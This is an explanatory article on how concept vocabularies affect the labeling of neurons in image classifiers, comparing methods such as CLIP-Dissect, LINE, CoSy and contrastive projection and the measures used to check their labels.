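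The two image collections are very different. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom photos tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. When Ramaswamy and colleagues used Pascal to explain how the network recognizes corn fields, "dog" was among the most important concepts.

Directions that an analyst finds from example photos also depend on which photos are used. For 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one linear classifier on ADE20k and another on Pascal. The classifiers generally detected their concepts well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

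With the list fixed at the 20,000 common words, CLIP-Dissect's average similarity to the class name was 0.53 for the ImageNet validation images, 0.39 for Broden's images and 0.37 for CIFAR-100's. The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 sets each have 50,000 images, so the 0.16 difference between them comes from what the images show and how sharp they are. Cutting the list from 20,000 words to 3,000 lowered the similarity by only 0.11, so the choice of images mattered at least as much as the choice of list in this test.

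CLIP-Dissect can still name some neurons correctly when the probe images don't show the relevant concept. CIFAR-100 has no photos of dogs, but with it as the probe set, CLIP-Dissect gave the correct breed for 46 of ResNet-50's 118 dog-breed neurons. Network Dissection could not have named any of them from these images, because it measures how much a neuron's activations overlap with the image regions that show a concept.

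### Words that are hard to learn and lists that are hard to read

An explanation such as "the network recognizes bathrooms by their toilets and showers" assumes that the network can recognize toilets and showers. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers to detect Broden's concepts from the features of an ImageNet network. They compared the classifiers' performance with how well the scene network recognizes its classes, using average precision adjusted for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For CUB, it was 2.3% for the bird attributes and 65.9% for the species.

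One existing method explained "bathroom" mainly with five concepts: toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five were harder to detect than a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a list should contain only concepts easier to learn than the classes they explain.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the concepts because the scene network was trained entirely on scenes, while the concept classifiers were single linear layers on features from another task. But using features from a scene network made no significant difference. The label-free method's last filter applies a similar rule but measures success against CLIP's scores instead of human annotations.

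Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked how many concepts people can use at once. They recruited 125 people, most with little machine learning experience, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants who saw a concept-based explanation marked which of its concepts appeared in a photo, then guessed which of four classes the network had predicted. A separate group saw only example images for each class.

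| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognized | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Participants took longer with explanations that used more concepts, and were no better at predicting the network's output. Even the shortest explanation was barely better than example images. When participants chose their preferred length, taking into account how many predictions each version explained correctly, 82% picked 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% picked 64.

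Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing a reader at most 32 concepts at a time. The full vocabulary can be much larger. Label-free bottlenecks have 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, which is close to this limit.

### Lists for specialists

Common English words do little to describe a network that reads medical images. In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) worked with two radiologists on a list of 763 terms for networks that analyze mammograms. The list has 369 mammography terms, such as "amorphous calcification", and 394 general words for colors, materials, objects and things in nature. The study also replaced CLIP with Mammo-CLIP, a similar model trained on mammograms and radiology reports.

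A term counted as captured if its similarity to a layer's neurons reached the layer's average. By this measure, a network trained on mammograms captured 240 of the mammography terms (65%) and 58 of the general words (15%). The general words are a useful control because if the list had contained only mammography terms, every label would have been a mammography term, whatever the neurons responded to.

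A network trained on ImageNet instead had more general words in its last layer, including "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet". The comparison is hard to interpret because Salahuddin and colleagues also changed the scoring model. The second scoring model's image and text encoders seem to have been trained separately, in which case similarity scores between them would mean little. Both networks were labeled from the same list, so the study doesn't show how the labels would differ with a general list.

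A specialist list can give a neuron a label that is more precise than the evidence supports. The five best terms for one neuron all contained the word "calcification". A radiologist confirmed that three of them appeared in the neuron's top images. A fourth, "secretory calcification", did not appear there, and the fifth, "stable calcification", cannot be judged from a single image because it describes a lack of change over time. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that the method matched the keyword and ignored the rest of the phrase. The list also included terms from ultrasound and MRI, which made up 24 of the 54 distinct mammography terms that the network missed, so the total overstates the gaps in what the network learned.

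A cleaner test changes only the list. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) did this for 64 latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on a skin-lesion model. The first list contained only eight diagnoses. The second added phrases written by GPT-5.2, which was given the images that most activated each latent and similar images that barely activated it.

With the longer list, CLIP-Dissect chose one of the new phrases for 57 of the 64 latents. To check the labels, Bouanani and colleagues used another dermatology model to score how well each label fitted each image, and correlated those scores with the latent's activations. Although almost all the labels changed, the average correlation rose only from 0.215 to 0.229, which is within the margin of error. Other scoring methods improved more with the new phrases, by 0.02 to 0.09. One of them labeled a latent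 "longitudinal nail streaks", a visual pattern that a list of diagnoses has no term for.

The same kind of test on ordinary photos started with the roughly 21,000 category names of a larger version of ImageNet. When phrases from a vision-language model were added, CLIP-Dissect switched to one of the new phrases for 86 of 200 neurons in ResNet-50. Images generated from its labels then activated the neurons at 39% of their maximum on average, up from 31%. In ResNet-101, the average rose from 36% to 40%. Even a very long general list can therefore be improved.

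Adding a better word to the list doesn't guarantee that the method will choose it. One ResNet-101 neuron responds to scenery with several trees, but CLIP-Dissect labeled it "dolmen", a kind of stone tomb. CLIP-Dissect still chose "dolmen" when a longer list included "natural forest setting", which activated the neuron at 25% of its maximum, compared with 2% for "dolmen".

For satellite images, the scoring has to change along with the list. According to *Aperture* (2026), bottlenecks that use CLIP-style scores struggle with attributes that don't belong to one central object, and relevant concepts in satellite images can cover areas of very different sizes. The paper therefore replaces the single score for the whole image with a method that adapts to the size of the concept and uses the known scale of the image. It also introduces a dataset of 800 images of industrial sites in six classes,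 because most existing satellite datasets have classes that a model can recognize without identifying any parts.

### Long lists and short lists

The main argument for a long list is coverage, and the statistical cost of extra words is surprisingly low. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far the chosen word can fall short of the best word on the list because the probe set is only a sample. Suppose the similarity measure is accuracy, meaning the share of images on which the neuron and the word agree. With $M$ words and $N$ images, the shortfall is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no more than

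$$2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.021 for a list of 1,000 words and 0.023 for a list of 20,000. Keeping the limit at 0.021 with the longer list would take only about 28% more images.

Rare concepts are a bigger problem, and long lists have more of them. If the measure is instead how well the neuron separates images with the concept from images without it, the limit also depends on how common the concept is. For a concept that appears in one in a thousand images, the limit is about 32 times as wide, which makes it useless even with 50,000 images. The calculation also assumes that the scores for each word are correct, so it doesn't account for CLIP's mistakes.

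When a list contains near-synonyms, a slightly different set of images can change which one is chosen to describe a neuron. The probability of missing the best word depends heavily on its lead over the runner-up, and near-synonyms have almost the same score. Either word may describe the neuron about equally well. Near-synonyms also make a bottleneck model larger and harder to simplify. Without the filter for similar concepts, Oikarinen and colleagues couldn't make the final layer of their ImageNet model sparse enough, and its accuracy was 70.90%, about one percentage point lower than with the filter.

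A long list therefore seems better for labeling existing units, as long as its words describe things that the images could show. A unit can't be labeled correctly if the right word is missing, whereas extra similar words mostly make the exact wording unstable. There is more reason to keep the list short for a bottleneck, because every word becomes part of the model and people have to read the result.

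Yan and colleagues propose showing this instability by drawing 100 new probe sets at random from the original images, with repeats allowed, and labeling the neuron with each one. They then report the most frequent labels, as many as are needed to cover at least 95 of the 100 runs. On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's labels varied more than Network Dissection's and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of the activations. The vocabulary may also contribute, since Broden's list of visual concepts has no such words. A set of labels shows the uncertainty better than a single word, but the guarantee that the set probably includes the right concept holds only if that concept is on the list.

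## How often is the chosen word wrong, and how can one tell?

The error rate of these methods depends on the layer and on how researchers test the label. In ResNet-50's final layer, where every neuron has a known correct label, CLIP-Dissect chose the wrong class name for 5% of neurons. Hidden neurons have no known correct labels, so researchers ask people whether a label fits or run an automatic test. The results vary because a label that fits the images that activate a neuron most can be a poor predictor of its response to other images.

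### Where spurious labels come from

CLIP-Dissect always returns its highest-scoring word, even if no word fits the neuron. It labeled one neuron in the first layer of ResNet-152 "music", which Oikarinen and Weng think is wrong. Human annotators and the captioning method MILAN couldn't find a clear concept for this neuron either, so it would have been best to leave it unlabeled.

Oikarinen and Weng suggest treating a neuron as uninterpretable if the SoftWPMI score of its best word is 0.16 or lower. They chose this cutoff using two evaluators' ratings of label quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the lowest at which the remaining labels average at least 0.75. By this rule, 22% of the neurons in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 30% of those in a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes are uninterpretable. The rejected labels still averaged 0.53, so many were at least partly right. The cutoff would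 probably need adjusting for another vocabulary, since SoftWPMI scores depend on the whole list.

Labels can also be wrong because CLIP has trouble separating a feature from the objects that usually have it. In the same layer of ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect chose "zebra" for a neuron that probably detects stripes and "underwater" for one that probably detects blue. Human annotators made the same mistake with the blue neuron. CLIP-Dissect also missed that another neuron responds to white backgrounds. Oikarinen and Weng explain that the method isn't good at focusing on the background.

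Another problem is that most methods examine only the images that activate a neuron most strongly. In their 2025 study of evaluation measures, Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six photos, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a neuron responds only to the first three. "Pet" and "animal" both fit all three, and one can tell that "animal" is too broad only by checking the other photos. A label can also be too narrow. If a polysemantic neuron responds to cats and cars but its top images all show cats, "cat" looks correct and the cars go unnoticed.

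### Ratings from people

Two evaluators judged CLIP-Dissect's labels for 500 random neurons, 50 from each of five layers in two networks. They looked at the ten images that activated each neuron most and said whether the label matched them. Oikarinen and Weng counted "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, and the average was 0.655. "Maybe" included labels that were too generic or fitted about half of the images, so the average doesn't mean that 34.5% of the labels were wrong. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons and opposite answers, one "yes" and one "no", for only 2.4%.

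Oikarinen and Weng later ran a larger study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with up to 200 neurons per layer and three raters per neuron. Raters again saw ten top images and rated how much they agreed with the label from 1 to 5. The labels averaged 3.57, while words drawn at random from the vocabulary for ten neurons per layer averaged 2.61. Crowd ratings are therefore noisy, and the real labels scored only about one point higher than random ones.

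| Layer | Evaluators, ResNet-18 | Evaluators, ResNet-50 | Crowd, ResNet-18 | Crowd, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.805 | 0.815 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| End of block 1 | 0.635 | 0.670 | 3.58 | 3.48 |
| End of block 2 | 0.635 | 0.550 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| End of block 3 | 0.410 | 0.640 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| End of block 4 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 3.71 | 3.50 |

The first layer has the highest ratings in every column, although "zebra", "underwater" and "music" came from the first layer of a similar network. Ratings of this kind can't reveal an error such as "underwater", because if all ten images show underwater scenes, the word fits them whether the neuron responds to the scene or just to the color.

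Raters who see only the top ten images from a probe set of more than 50,000 don't see images that show the concept but leave the neuron inactive, so they have no reason to reject a label that is too broad. They also don't see which images activate the neuron more weakly.

### Testing a label on generated images

An automatic test can check whether a neuron responds to new images of the concept. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, use the label as a prompt for an image generator and record the neuron's activations on the results. They compare these activations, $A_1$, with the activations $A_0$ on a control set of ordinary photos, such as ImageNet's validation images. The comparison uses two scores. The first is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the share of all pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more than the control photo does:

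$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|} \sum_{a \in A_0} \sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

A value of 1 means that every generated image beats every control photo, and 0.5 is what a random label would get on average. The other score is the mean activation difference (MAD), which also reflects the size of the gap. It divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation $s_0$ of the control activations:

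$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{s_0}$$

Suppose three generated images have activations of 5, 6 and 2, and three control photos have activations of 1, 3 and 0. The generated image has the higher activation in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. The averages are 4.33 for the generated images and 1.33 for the controls. Dividing the difference by the controls' standard deviation of 1.53 gives a MAD of about 2.

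Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on final-layer neurons, whose correct labels are known. In ResNet-18, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46, while random class names had 0.47 and −0.11. Generated images activated the neurons slightly more than real photos of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily.

CoSy clearly separates a correct label from an unrelated one, but it is less suited to catching the errors that CLIP-Dissect makes in early layers. Images generated from the prompt "zebra" contain stripes, so a stripe neuron will respond strongly to them and the wrong label will pass. LINE outscored CLIP-Dissect on CoSy, but Zaigrajew and colleagues note that LINE also generates images from candidate words in a similar way, which may give it an advantage.

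### Which measures notice a bad label?

An alternative is to score every image in a dataset for the label and correlate those scores with the neuron's activations. If $a_i$ is the activation on image $i$ and $c_i$ is how strongly the image shows the concept, the correlation over $N$ images is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\, \sigma_c}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. The values of $c_i$ can come from human annotations or from a model such as SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP. This measure counts every image, including those that show the concept without activating the neuron.

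Oikarinen and colleagues used two sanity checks to compare 18 measures of how well a concept describes a neuron. Both checks start with a neuron's correct concept and the images marked as showing it. The missing labels test removes the mark from a random half of those images to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of marked images to imitate a label that is too broad. A useful measure should give a lower score in both cases. WPMI had mixed results on the extra labels test.

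They ran the tests in eight settings with vision and language models, and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure had to reach 90% to pass. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top images that show the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% |
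| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, on half top and half random images | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Raters estimate the first row when they look at top images. Marking more images as "animal" can never lower this score, which is the share of top images that show an animal. Adding random images to the top ones isn't enough to correct this, because the top images are still heavily overrepresented.

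Most of the other failures involve rare concepts. The invented neuron from the earlier example responds equally to 50 zebra photos out of 50,000 images and to nothing else, so the correct label has an AUC of 1. A label that covers only 25 of the zebras still has an AUC above 0.999, because the other 25 are a tiny share of the 49,975 images without the label. The correlation, however, drops from 1 to 0.71. A label that covers all 50 zebras and 50 other animals also has a correlation of 0.71. Accuracy hardly changes in either case, because nearly all the images neither activate the neuron nor have the label.

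CoSy's generated images worsen the bias toward narrow labels. CoSy treats every control photo as an image without the concept, although some may show it. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that tests on generated images shouldn't be the only evidence for a label.

Five measures passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, and two designed for rare classes, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity, for example, is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Correlation can confirm a wrong label when a model supplies the values of $c_i$, as would happen if SigLIP confused blue with underwater scenes the way CLIP does.

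### Asking people about more than the top images

People could supply the values of $c_i$ instead, but having three people rate each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for one label would cost about $600. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to estimate the correlation in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). A small random sample doesn't work because it will often contain no images of a rare concept.

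Their solution is importance sampling, which picks the most informative images more often. SigLIP first makes a rough estimate of the concept's presence in every image. The probability of picking image $i$ is then roughly

$$q_i \propto \lvert \bar a_i \, \bar c_i \rvert$$

where the bars mean that both quantities have been rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Images that activate the neuron strongly and seem to show the concept have the largest products. To keep the estimate unbiased, each rating then gets a weight of $1/(N q_i)$. If an image was 20 times as likely to be picked as under random sampling, its rating counts one-twentieth as much. A mistake by SigLIP therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't push it in one direction. The method needed about a thirtieth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy.

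Raters also make mistakes. On images with known labels, Mechanical Turk workers were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, if 50 of 50,000 images show a concept, one rater per image would correctly mark about 44 of the 50 and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. Averaging a few ratings or taking a majority vote helps only somewhat.

Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with a prior probability that the image shows the concept. Let $\beta$ be the prior, $\eta$ the error rate, and suppose that $\alpha$ of $m$ raters say yes. Then the probability that the concept is present is

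$$c_i = \frac{\beta\,(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\,\eta^{\,m-\alpha}}{\beta\,(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\,\eta^{\,m-\alpha} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^{\alpha}\,(1-\eta)^{m-\alpha}}$$

If raters err 13% of the time and the prior is 1%, yes answers from two raters raise the probability only to 31%. If the prior is instead SigLIP's estimate for the image, and that estimate is 50%, the same two answers raise the probability to 98%. Using SigLIP's estimates as priors cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

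The study covered 100 neurons in a late layer of each of two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, with labels from five methods. It used 90 images per label and two raters per image, and cost $720. Without the two techniques, it would have cost an estimated $108,000. Linear Explanations, limited here to one concept per neuron, did best with an average correlation of 0.195, followed by CLIP-Dissect with 0.160. The other three methods, two of which use large language models to write descriptions, scored between 0.120 and 0.125. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the two language-model methods do worse because they focus on the images that activate a neuron most, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because their quality varies more from neuron to neuron.

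These correlations are low. A label with a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Yet crowd workers had rated CLIP-Dissect's labels for the same ResNet-50 layer 3.50 out of 5 on the top images. Rater errors explain part of the gap, but many neurons also can't be described well in one word. In automatic scoring with SigLIP, the best one-word method reached only 0.24 on this layer, and CLIP-Dissect reached 0.19.

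*Beyond Top Activations*, a revised version of this work by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, was presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. It used 180 images per label and three raters per image. Linear Explanations again had the highest average correlation, at 0.213, followed by CLIP-Dissect at 0.146. This comparison may favor Linear Explanations because SigLIP supplied the priors, and Linear Explanations learns its labels from SigLIP's scores. When every image had the same low prior, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant.

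### Subtracting what accompanies the feature

Better tests can reveal a spurious label, but they don't supply the right one. Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), a labeling method that Bouanani and colleagues introduced in 2026, is meant to prevent labels that name an accompanying object instead of the feature. It extends SemanticLens, which averages the CLIP embeddings of a neuron's top images and picks the closest word. If a neuron detects cartons and many of its top images show a cat in a carton, SemanticLens may label it "cat".

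CSP pairs each top image $x^+$ with a contrastive image $x^-$. This is the most similar image, according to CLIP, among those that activate the neuron less than average. For a cat in a carton, it might be a cat without a carton. The method then subtracts what the two have in common. If $\phi$ is an image's embedding, rescaled to length 1, the adjusted embedding is

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\, \bigl(\phi(x^+) \cdot \phi(x^-)\bigr)\, \phi(x^-)$$

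The constant $\gamma$ sets how much of the shared part is subtracted, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In an invented example with two coordinates, the first stands for "carton" and the second for "cat". The top image is (0.6, 0.8) and the contrastive image is (0, 1), so their dot product is 0.8. Without subtraction, "cat" scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. With $\gamma = 1$ the result is (0.6, 0), and with $\gamma = 0.5$ it is (0.6, 0.4), so "carton" scores higher in both cases. CSP adds up these adjusted embeddings for 30 top images, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the word that best matches the sum.

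In a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP, one latent had spiders in nearly all of its top images, and other methods gave it labels such as "garden spider". Images generated from those labels barely activated it, but images generated from CSP's label, "spider web", activated it strongly. One of the latent's top five images showed a web without a spider.

CSP can subtract too much. Other methods correctly labeled one latent "elephant". Its contrastive images showed other animals from the same habitat, so CSP removed much of what elephants share with them and chose "elephant tree", a plant. Halving the subtraction gave "African elephant". The problem was worse for skin lesions, where the top images and their contrastive partners had an average similarity of 0.96. With the eight diagnoses as the vocabulary, CSP with full subtraction had a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.215 for CLIP-Dissect.

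Bouanani and colleagues tested CSP on ordinary photos, using 200 neurons from each of four models and the category names from the larger version of ImageNet as the vocabulary. For ResNet-50, images generated from CSP's labels activated the neurons at 34.4% of their maximum on average, compared with 31.1% for CLIP-Dissect. The gains for the other three models were between 1 and 4 percentage points. This measure uses only images of the label, so it can't detect a label that is too narrow. Correlation can detect such labels, and on that measure CSP scored 0.242 across the four models, barely above CLIP-Dissect's 0.237. Linear Explanations scored higher than both, at 0.276. Bouanani and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the labels, and they note that a label can score well on all of these measures and still be unintuitive.

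## How often is the right concept missing from the list?

The most direct estimate comes from LINE, which compares words from a fixed list with new words from a language model. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that a new word scored highest for 25% of neurons on average, and for up to 44% in one setting. But to score highest, a new word only has to activate the neuron more strongly than a handful of alternatives do, so this result doesn't prove that the list lacked the right concept.

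### How LINE searches for a better word

LINE starts with the 1,000 class names of ImageNet. For each neuron, it averages the activations over 50 validation photos of each class. It puts the five class names with the highest averages on a scoreboard, along with five random ones to widen the search. It then uses the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to make five pictures for each of the ten names, and scores each name by the neuron's average activation on its pictures.

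Then, in each of ten rounds, the small language model Llama 3.1 8B uses the scoreboard to propose a concept of one to three words related to the high scorers. The image generator draws the concept, and the neuron's activations determine its score. After the tenth round, the language model proposes one more concept to summarize the best three. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

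For one neuron in a ResNet-50 that classifies scenes, the starting concepts were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model's second proposal, "flat surface", scored 0.11. Its third, "weightlifting", scored 1.46, and no later proposal came close. Three of the ten proposals repeated names that already had scores. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

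"Weightlifting" is clearly better than "pool table", but it may not be the right concept either. Pictures of weightlifting often show a gym, and this network classifies scenes, so the neuron could be responding to gyms. The language model never generated "gym" as a candidate. Zaigrajew and colleagues also note that the search converged on weights and missed other things the neuron might respond to.

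### What the 25% measures

The figure covers 100 neurons in a late layer of each of six networks. Zaigrajew and colleagues also scored the label each neuron would have had without the language model, which is the best of the ten starting names. The table compares labels with and without the language model on CoSy's AUC, which uses generated images, and on the correlation between the neuron's activations and SigLIP's scores for the label on real photos.

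| Network | AUC, starting names | AUC, LINE | Correlation, starting names | Correlation, LINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| DINOv3, trained without labels | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
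| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.047 |

The new words raise the AUC for every network, which is expected because LINE picks the word whose generated images activate the neuron most. The average gain almost disappears on real photos, and three of the six networks do slightly worse. The two scene networks gain the most on real photos. This fits the idea that the list is missing concepts, since ImageNet classes are mostly objects and animals rather than scenes.

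Some wins are also trivial. For one neuron, "barber's chair" beat the class name "barber chair" by 2.16 to 2.12. For another, "marsh bird species" beat "dowitcher", a marsh bird, by 2.27 to 2.24. Each score is an average over only five pictures, so leads this small could be due to chance. LINE also scored only ten of the 1,000 class names on generated pictures. If one of the other 990 would have scored highest, the right word was on the list but LINE didn't test it.

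The search can also miss concepts that are absent from the list, so the 25% figure is too low. When Zaigrajew and colleagues allowed 20 rounds instead of ten for two of the networks, the search kept finding better words at a steady rate until about the 15th. More rounds don't help if the starting words are misleading. In a test on another ResNet-50, LINE labeled one feature "graduation attire", but LINE's pictures activated the feature less than DiffExplainer's did. DiffExplainer uses gradients to optimize the image generator's prompt. Zaigrajew and colleagues think the search failed because the feature is hard to describe and the ImageNet names on the scoreboard were unrelated to it. The image generator can also fail, especially on abstract phrases. In the weightlifting search, "weighted axis" scored 0.16, but the pictures may not have shown what the phrase meant.

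The rate could be higher or lower with a starting list of 20,000 common English words. "Weightlifting" is an ordinary word and could easily be on the list. But the list contains only single words, so it lacks "suspension bridge", an ImageNet class name that LINE assigned to one neuron. CLIP-Dissect, using this list, labeled that neuron "bridging".

The rate also depends on the length of the list. When Zaigrajew and colleagues cut the 1,000 names to a random 200 or 100, the share of neurons with a new word as their label rose to as much as 58%. Even when Bouanani and colleagues began with about 21,000 names, CLIP-Dissect still often selected an added phrase. Each rate applies to one combination of list, network and scoring method, so none is a general rate of missing concepts.

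### Neurons without a good word and classes without a distinguishing one

In two networks, 22% and 30% of neurons scored below the cutoff that Oikarinen and Weng suggest for CLIP-Dissect. These figures are close to LINE's, but they measure something else and are a less direct estimate of how often the right concept is missing. A neuron can fall below the cutoff because no word on the list fits it, because it responds to several unrelated things, or because CLIP doesn't recognize its concept. A neuron can also pass the cutoff when the list contains a related word but not the exact one.

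In principle, one can separate these causes by adding words to the list and checking whether the neuron's best label improves. SoftWPMI isn't suitable for this comparison because its score changes with the length of the list even if the label stays the same. A measure that scores each label separately, such as correlation, avoids this problem.

In a concept bottleneck model, a missing concept can cause a wrong prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues found such errors in their label-free ImageNet model, which mistook a barn spider for a European garden spider. The model can't distinguish the two using concepts that describe spiders in general, however accurately it scores them. Another of their examples involves two species of snake, which may differ in fine patterns that are hard to put into words.

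They didn't report how common these errors are or correct them. Changing a weight in the final layer takes seconds, but adding a concept requires retraining both the concept layer and the final layer. They also warn that GPT-3 sometimes leaves out an important concept, by chance or for lack of specialist knowledge, and suggest that the automatic list would work best with a human expert's help.

### Combining words that are already there

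The easiest remedy is to combine existing words. A list of 20,000 words yields about 200 million pairs, too many to test for every neuron, but the 100 best single words that Oikarinen and Weng used give only 4,950 if order doesn't matter. This can recover a concept such as "suspension bridge" if both words made the top 100 and CLIP correctly encodes the meaning of the phrase, but it fails when a necessary word fits the neuron poorly by itself.

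Zaigrajew and colleagues tested combinations on a larger scale. When they joined LINE's three best concepts with "and", the average correlation rose from 0.047 to 0.072. They made the same comparison for INVERT, which labels neurons with ImageNet class names and can link several of them with logical operators such as "or". Its correlation rose from 0.024 with one name to 0.051 with up to three, without any new words.

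On this measure, using three words instead of one helped far more than using the language model's new words, which raised the correlation by only 0.002. Many neurons that seem to lack a word may need several, because they respond to different things or because each available word covers only part of their concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues still kept single labels as their main method because combinations can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

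### Learning a vector first and looking for its word afterwards

For bottleneck models, one can learn what the list lacks before putting it into words. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, begin with a model that compares CLIP's image embedding $f$ with the embeddings of the listed words, which form the rows of a matrix $W$. They then add a few vectors without names, the rows of $U$:

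$$\hat y = \Psi_c(Wf) + \Psi_r(Uf)$$

Here $\Psi_c$ and $\Psi_r$ are linear classifiers, and $\hat y$ contains the class scores. For each batch of images, training first adjusts $\Psi_c$ using the words alone. It then holds $\Psi_c$ fixed and trains the unnamed vectors and their classifier to correct the remaining errors, so these vectors mainly encode information that the words couldn't express.

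Shang and colleagues added such vectors to a label-free model for CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose with each added vector and leveled off at about 15. The list had well over 100 concepts, so by this measure it was missing a modest amount of useful information.

The next step replaces the unnamed vectors one at a time. The method removes one and adds a new vector $v$, which starts near the average of the word embeddings. Training adjusts $v$ to improve the classification and, at the same time, pulls it toward words in a larger candidate list by minimizing

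$$L_{\mathrm{sim}} = 1 - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{t \,\in\, \mathrm{top}_M(v)} \cos(v, t)$$

where $\mathrm{top}_M(v)$ contains the $M$ candidate embeddings closest to $v$. The best setting was $M = 5$. With only one candidate, $v$ tends to get stuck at the first word it approaches, and with too many it moves back and forth between words. The weight of this term also matters. If it is too low, $v$ ends up far from every word, and if it is too high, $v$ settles on a convenient word that does little for the classification.

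In one case, the starting list couldn't distinguish a honeybee from a dragonfly, so the method added "nectar". In another, it added "rough", which separated hawthorns from smoother peaches. Roughness is visible in the photo, but nectar usually isn't, so the "nectar" vector may respond to flowers instead. The formula also only requires $v$ to be close to several words, so the name may be approximate.

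These are the accuracies before and after the additions, with two other models for comparison. The annotated model uses attributes that people marked in the images, and the linear classifier uses CLIP's features without concepts.

| Dataset | Starting words | After additions | Annotated attributes | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 79.0% | 89.8% | 89.6% | 94.3% |
| Electronics | 77.1% | 80.5% | 78.3% | 86.6% |
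| Fruit | 43.6% | 66.2% | 55.4% | 73.9% |
| Hairstyles | 14.3% | 38.6% | 33.9% | 49.2% |
| Vehicles | 75.5% | 83.0% | 79.1% | 86.7% |
| Birds (CUB) | 59.9% | 62.4% | 65.1% | 72.1% |

The additions closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap between the starting words and the linear classifier for fruit, but only about a fifth for birds. Shang and colleagues took their candidates from the nouns and adjectives in descriptions of everyday photos, and they suggest that subjects with fine distinctions need a specialized candidate list. The method finds gaps in the first list automatically, but it fills them from a second list and depends on CLIP to connect those words to images. The gains in accuracy don't show that the added names are right, since an unnamed vector could have helped just as much.

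*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) groups this method with the hybrid post-hoc models of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, whose second path leaves the missing information unnamed.

### Captions and experiments

Other methods generate a description from the images instead of choosing one from a list. Describe-and-Dissect, a method from 2025, crops the images that activate a neuron most and uses a captioning model to describe the crops. A language model condenses the captions into candidate labels. An image generator then creates images for each candidate, and the method selects a label based on how the neuron responds to them.

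This can recover a concept missing from a predefined list if the captioning model includes it in a caption. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that cropped images were often hard to interpret, which led to vague labels such as "various perched creatures". In their CoSy tests on the four ResNets, Describe-and-Dissect scored between 0.77 and 0.85, below LINE in every case.

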